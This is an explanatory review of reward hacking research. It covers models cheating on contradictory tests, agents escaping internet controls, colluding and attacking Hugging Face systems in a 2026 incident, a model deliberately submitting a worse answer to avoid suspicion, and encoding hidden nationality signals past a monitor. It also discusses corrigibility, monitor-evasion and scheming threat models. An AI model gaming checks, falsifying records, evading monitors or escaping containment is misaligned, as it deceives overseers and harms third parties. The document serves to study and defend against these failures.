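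Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on short problems with contradictory tests from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report any flawed test. The same instruction reduced cheating on repair tasks only from 66% to 54%, but the rate fell to 9% when they also let the model end the task by asking for human help. This suggests that many models cheated because they had no obvious alternative, although the option to ask for help made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

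### Newer models and a clearer instruction

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used the same idea to test seven newer models in September and October 2026. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. The instructions told the model to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts:

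| Model | Attempts with cheating | Attempts in which it edited the tests | Cheating attempts that it clearly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Most of this was gaming. Even the edits to the tests are ambiguous, because Qwen described one as fixing a bug. The researchers used Claude to help write their data-collection code, but they measured cheating from the models' final code and released everything for others to check.

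In 97% of cheating attempts, the models' reasoning noted that the test contradicted the specification, and in 34% it described their own approach as a hack or cheating. Asking the models about their intentions beforehand would not have revealed that they would cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86% of the real tasks.

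Ozer and Nti then added an instruction saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 further attempts. The models may have cheated earlier because they were unsure which instruction mattered more, but a reward-seeker would also stop cheating if it learned that an honest report was acceptable. The result can't distinguish these explanations because the added instruction changed how the models understood the task and probably also what they believed about the grader.

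A warning that a human auditor would review every change is slightly more informative, because it left the task unchanged. It reduced cheating from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 57 of 60 attempts to 26 of 60 for Kimi K3. It had little effect on DeepSeek and Qwen. These results suggest that some models' behavior depends on who is checking, but the planned test across the first five models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

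### Gridworlds in text

A model can also appear to game a reward that it doesn't understand. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted a well-known set of gridworld safety tests into text, each with an observed (proxy) reward and a hidden (intended) one. The researchers first showed four large models the grid and available actions, without explaining the goal or what earned reward.

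Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, comes closest to wireheading. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden one, which is consistent with input tampering. However, 13.3 is well below the maximum observed reward of about 55, and a model without information about its goal could reach the bucket by wandering around.

In another test, the designers wanted the agent not to avoid a tile that might shut it down. One Qwen model got a high hidden reward because it mistook the tile for something to collect. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single reward tile, much like the boat that circled in Coast Runners. But it averaged only 9.4 on the observed reward, compared with 24.1 for a Qwen model that completed laps as intended. GPT-5-mini's behaviour isn't really reward hacking, because it was a poor way to earn even the observed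 reward.

Training produced clearer examples. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the observed reward. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 on the observed reward in Boat Race but almost nothing on the hidden one, because they moved back and forth instead of completing laps.

The models found this trick so early that they never tried a full lap. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed a similar failure in another gridworld. These results fit Turner's account and don't require a desire for reward. The researchers did not train models on Tomato Watering, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would teach a language model to use the bucket.

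### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test for reward-seeking is to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made copies of each version, each trained on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

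| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the late version did what the grader supposedly rewarded. When that was honesty, the model usually kept its promise, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. A habit of finishing tasks at any cost would not produce this pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. Believing that the grader preferred a behaviour made the ordinary version 33 percentage points more likely to choose it, on average, and versions trained to hack 86 points more likely.

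This is the strongest experimental evidence here for reward-seeking. It doesn't show that the models would tamper with their reward, because the experiment gave them no way to do so. It also depends on invented documents. Jose and Stastny found that such documents can change what a model says without having the expected effect on later training, but this is a weaker objection to this experiment because Højmark and colleagues measured what the models did straight after reading the documents, with no later training.

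A model can also cheat on this test. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as an evaluation and wrote the code the user preferred. A reward-seeker would do the same if it expected evaluators to favour loyalty to users.

Højmark and colleagues also cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes the model's safety testing. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that acted only to maximise its score would have submitted the correct answers, unless it predicted that it would lose the reward if someone checked.

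### How cheating changes a measured ability

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

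| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the same tasks without cheating.

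In METR's examples, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found hidden code that revealed the expected answer. This is gaming because the scorer still works as designed. METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, but warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card.

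METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR also said that a later model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying if training had taught it to avoid detection. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### The Hugging Face incident

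The clearest attempt at wireheading outside a designed experiment happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the internal model was mainly responsible.

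METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents were trying to achieve. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that faults in the benchmark had made impossible, so they looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them.

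Accounts of the motive differ. Small (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were searching for answers online, which OpenAI calls reward hacking. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better, because the agents had already found a way to produce the answers but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the answers alone would have earned a pass.

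Stealing answers would count as gaming, but the agents in this incident also looked for ways to change the grading and the records of their own work. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This was attempted input tampering, although the check it targeted apparently didn't exist.

The agents' mistake is also good evidence that they were reward-seekers in Højmark's sense. An agent with a simple habit of cheating would have submitted the answer as soon as it had one, but these agents kept working because of a false belief about their grader.

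It is less clear that each agent wanted reward for itself. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own reward would normally refuse. But METR notes that agents who expected to be disqualified sometimes took these risks, and they had little reward left to lose. Others may have been following assignments, since one agent coordinated much of the work.

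The evidence has other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The agents that communicated were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so their behaviour may not be typical of the models. According to Axios, OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently contributed to the behaviour.

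The faulty tasks were much like those in ImpossibleBench, where honest work can't earn a pass. GPT-5 cheated much less there when it could stop and ask for human help. Nobody has shown whether the same option would have stopped the agents in July.

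## How should rewards be designed for agents that learn?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have acted on a belief about their grader, whereas the CoinRun agent ran past the coin that would have earned it a reward. A reward that suits one of these agents may fail with the other, and designers have to choose one before they know which kind of agent training will produce. Some proposals work only if the trained agent pursues its reward, while others use reward to instil a different goal and fail if the agent pursues reward itself.

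Turner's account suggests a plan that relies on the agent not pursuing reward. The household robot's owner rewards it for clean floors, keeps the reward button out of its reach, and relies on training to make it care about floors. If the robot comes to want reward instead, the plan fails as soon as it can reach the button or tape over its lens. This is a real risk for language models, because in the experiments on o3 the late version did what it believed its grader rewarded. Inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt so that a hack counts as permitted, relies in a similar way on what training instils.

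A few remedies depend less on the agent's motives but require information that designers often lack. Screening experience before the agent learns from it requires clean starting data, and penalizing a tampering action requires knowing which action is tampering.

### Making an agent accept correction

A goal is *corrigible* if it gives the agent no reason to avoid updates that arrive through channels its designers chose, including an order to shut down. Most goals are not corrigible. For example, a robot whose goal is clean floors has a reason to avoid being switched off or given another goal, because it would then clean fewer floors.

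Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible one, for an agent that pursues its reward:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. Every action a then has two versions, a₀, which refuses updates, and a₁, which accepts them.
2. Estimate the return that the action would bring under the original goal if the agent refused updates.
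3. Give the agent this estimate as its reward, whichever version it chooses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting.
4. Deliver the reward after the agent chooses the action but before the action takes effect, and set the discount factor to zero so that later rewards don't count.

The new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\,\mathbb{1}[i=1]$$

where Q_G is the expected return under the original goal G, and the last term adds δ only when the agent accepts.

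Suppose the robot can drive straight to a dirty kitchen, but its owner will switch it off on the way half the time. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 10. The robot could first unplug her transmitter, a detour that loses 1. With δ = 0.5, the values are:

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight there, refuse to switch off | 10 | 10 |
| Drive straight there, accept | 5 | 10.5 |
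| Unplug the transmitter first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the transmitter first, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The robot can refuse an order without penalty, so it never gains by taking the detour. It also has no reason to refuse, because accepting earns slightly more reward. It gets this bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not an order arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

Hudson proved that, until the first update, an agent with the transformed goal achieves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly. The proof assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Every other way of blocking updates must also lose the agent at least a little reward, because the transformed reward doesn't discourage methods that lose none.

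An action also can't raise its own reward by changing the reward function, because the reward arrives before the change. However, the estimate Q_G keeps any fault in the original goal. If taping over the lens was the robot's best plan before, it still is, although the robot will now let its owner correct it.

In a gridworld test, an agent had to cross two tiles that each sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. Only one tile was an approved channel for updates. With both tiles active, agents with the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs. None of the four alternatives exceeded 10%, including one that offered a large reward for accepting. Agents that could not refuse disabled the approved signal in advance in about 63% of runs. The transformation's advantage was smaller in a second gridworld, where a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well.

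Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt, without training them on it. The models had to pass coding tests and knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt gave them the ordinary goal and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on the tests 92% of the time, as expected, because the transformation preserves the original goal of passing them. The experiment shows that models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, which is easier than learning it from reward.

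If training leaves the robot caring about clean floors instead of its reward, the protection weakens. The robot again has a reason to avoid being switched off, and a bonus it doesn't care about can't outweigh that reason. Hudson expects the training to help anyway, because accepting an update always earned more than refusing it, so the robot may accept out of habit. But habit offers less protection if the agent can plan, because it might think of a way to block updates that wasn't among those it tried in training.

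### Making an agent indifferent to monitoring

Hudson's *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals* (2025) applies the same construction to monitors. The agent can freely overwrite a monitor's report, and its reward for each action is the value that action would have if the agent overwrote the report. This makes the agent indifferent to overwriting, so a small bonus for leaving the report alone is enough to make it prefer to do so. The resulting agent has no reason to work against the monitor, but it also has no reason to help the monitor understand what it sees.

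The more obvious approach is to penalise the agent when the monitor catches it. Suppose the robot writes down its plans, and a monitor reads that it intends to push dirt under the sofa. A penalty makes that behaviour less likely, so the robot does more of whatever else earned reward, including honest cleaning but also hiding dirt without mentioning it in the plan. Once the robot learns to hide dirt without getting caught, the monitor finds nothing more to penalise.

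Under the transformed goal, tricking the monitor brings no extra reward, so training is less likely to select for it. Hudson supports this with a conceptual argument but no experiments, and would want much stronger theory and evidence before recommending that anyone train on what monitors catch.

### Is a penalty for cheating a penalty for getting caught?

Byrnes thinks the difficulty extends to almost every reward function in use. In *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025), he calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Examples include a game score and the output of a reward model that rates a chatbot's answers.

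Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if the floor looks clean, but −1 if its owner finds dirt under the furniture. She always checks under the living-room sofa and never under the one in the study. If the robot's estimates start at 0 and move a tenth of the way towards each new reward, then after 20 attempts in each room it values hiding dirt at about −0.88 in the living room and +0.88 in the study. The owner meant to teach it that hiding dirt is bad, but she would have given the same rewards to teach it not to get caught, and the rewards fit that lesson better.

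Byrnes expects a capable agent to generalise from small cases like this one and come to like breaking rules whenever it can get away with it. It would pretend to cooperate while looking for opportunities to break them. His main example is an AI that secretly copies itself onto the internet, where the copy gathers money and computing power. The copy's help would make almost any reward easier to earn, whether that reward comes from a video game or from the graders of a scientific paper. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find effective strategies.

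Designers could set *honeypots*, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and penalise the agent for taking them. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner whom the guards have punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gate open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but did not make him want to stay. Byrnes recommends honeypots for checking an agent's motives but doubts that they can shape those motives.

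Training might favour "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" because it is simpler. Byrnes replies that agents already learn exceptions that help to predict reward, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. His reply holds only if the agent has cheated successfully often enough to learn the exception.

A more serious objection, from a commenter on the post, is that AI assistants helping to supervise an agent don't have to catch every violation. They only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which is a high bar but much lower than perfection. The commenter also complains that Byrnes assumes a flawlessly capable agent but flawed supervisors. Byrnes concedes that capable assistants might limit how far the agent's behaviour deteriorates, but maintains that the agent would still want to cheat if it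 were sure of success. Whether a few undetected violations are enough to create that desire is an empirical question that his argument doesn't settle.

The same commenter doubts that training would reward long-term schemes, since each reward covers a limited period of behaviour. Byrnes answers that a planner's ambitions can span more time than its training did, and gives the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expects training periods to lengthen as companies train AI systems on longer tasks.

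Experiments support the first half of Byrnes's argument better than the second. Uesato's penalised agent learned to tamper without triggering the detector, but it did so in its training environment and for the reward it was trained on, which is very different from wanting to escape.

### Rewards that read the agent's thoughts

Byrnes's alternative is a reward that also depends on the agent's internal states. He argues that the human drives behind morality and self-image work this way, with brain circuits that roughly interpret a person's thoughts and feed the result into the reward function. A robot with such a reward could lose reward for planning to hide dirt, even in the study, where nobody looks. A robot that dislikes deceit would then behave differently from one that only dislikes getting caught.

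Nobody yet knows which internal states to reward, and reading them isn't enough. A curiosity reward already depends on the agent's own predictions, and Byrnes thinks it makes an agent harder to align. A commenter points out that an agent might learn to fake any internal sign of sincerity the reward depends on. The rule would then become "follow the rules unless you can fool the thought-reader". Byrnes partly agrees. Fooling the thought-reader would be a form of input tampering, since its reading is an input to the reward function.

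Rewarding a language model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning can teach the model to conceal bad behaviour instead of avoiding it. The reasoning is tempting to reward because developers can read it without special tools, but OpenAI aims to hide it from the automated graders that help set its models' rewards, to avoid this problem. Redwood Research's *A Review of "Investigating the Consequences of Accidentally Grading CoT During RL"* discusses training runs in which some graders saw it anyway. Rewarding reasoning isn't always harmful. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* argues that monitoring becomes easier if the only way to write high-scoring reasoning is to do the computations that improve the answer.

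### Rewarding plans that make sense to an overseer

MONA, whose full name is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes the reward for carrying out a hack over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack *multi-step* if it needs at least two actions that are each insufficient alone. An ordinary agent chooses action a_i in state s_i to maximise the first of these expressions, while MONA uses the second:

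$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r(s_j,a_j)\right]\qquad\qquad r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate made without seeing the action's consequences. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only because the overseer approves of each step.

In the camera experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. It earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 at every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera first could push in a second box.

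Suppose the honest route takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25. Without discounting, they earn 0.90 and 1.75, so ordinary training favours the hack. Suppose instead that the overseer approves each step according to the return it expects from honest behaviour afterwards. A step towards the hole leaves nine more steps and gets an approval of 0.91. A step towards blocking the camera leaves eleven and gets 0.89. Neither figure includes the second box, so the agent heads for the hole even if the overseer doesn't recognise the hack.

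Farquhar and colleagues found that agents became more likely to hack their reward as they optimised over more future steps. When the approval was noisy, agents had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons were long enough for agents to do the task but too short for them to hack the reward.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, also reports a clear contrast for neural networks, using the original experiment's published data. Ordinary training ended with a hacking rate of 91.5% and intended behaviour in 7.7% of cases. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

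### Tests, loans and hidden messages

Farquhar and colleagues also trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks with two steps each. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward if the tests were valid and correct, even if they covered very little of the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and both models tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

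In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The model with ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without information about the applicant's nationality. It had learned to pass this information to itself through the tone of the summary. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply, but the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

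The monitor may not have taught the model to conceal nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still concealed nationality in the tone. The researchers suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

In this task, hacking returned under MONA when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers based approval on a frozen model's later decision, and the model in training learned to hide information about nationality in the summary for the frozen model to use.

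### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably make agents less capable. Their example is a move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first thought was a blunder and later judged brilliant. They think an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty finding that move. They intend the method for much more capable systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they would first improve the detection of reward hacking. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he expects the loss of capability to be too large.

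Hudson's transformation avoids this loss by using the agent's own forecast of its return instead of an overseer's. The agent can then learn strategies that no person would have thought of, including reward hacks that people would not have approved.

Heath tested a less resource-intensive overseer, built from classifiers trained to predict intended and hacked behaviour. With the best version, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time and otherwise mostly failed at the task. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

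MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and using other methods to address single-step hacks.

### Verifiers and rubrics

For language models, a single step is often a whole answer, and the reward depends on how well that answer can be checked. A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that, for example, compares a maths answer with a key or runs code against tests. When no program can check the answer, developers can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another language model uses to grade the answer. Redwood Research describes the graders in some recent OpenAI training as language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which inform the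 reward.

Rewards from programs and rubrics are both behaviourist in Byrnes's sense, and both can misjudge an answer. A program verifies only that the answer passes its check. A rubric has a further weakness, because its criteria often describe signs of a good answer or ways of reaching one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions commonly mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it.

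Suppose a rubric for medical questions gives one point each for stating the correct dose, citing a guideline and advising the patient to see a doctor. An answer with a dangerous dose can earn two points out of three, the same as an answer with the correct dose and one of the other items. Giving no points unless the dose is correct would remove this loophole, if the grader has the correct dose to check against.

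How often models exploit their checkers depends heavily on the task and the instructions. In Hudson's experiment, the three models exploited the tests in 87% to 92% of attempts on average, depending on the prompt. But the tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where cheating is the only way to pass, and the prompt made passing the goal. When Ozer and Nti told models to follow the specification, the rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. These figures measure how readily models exploit a faulty test, and ordinary training sets should contain a much smaller share of faulty tests. They also don't apply to rubrics, where the grader is a language model that a persuasive answer might mislead.

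Even rare faults can have a large effect on training. Suppose 2% of coding problems have a test that no honest solution can pass. On one of these problems, a model makes eight attempts, and only the one that cheats passes. Under GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. Training on that problem can only reinforce cheating, and the model may then cheat on problems it could have solved honestly.

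For now, this kind of cheating is easy to detect. In Hudson's experiment, another language model caught more than 99% of it. Developers can use such a monitor to find and repair faulty tests, which removes the reward for the hack without penalising the model for getting caught.
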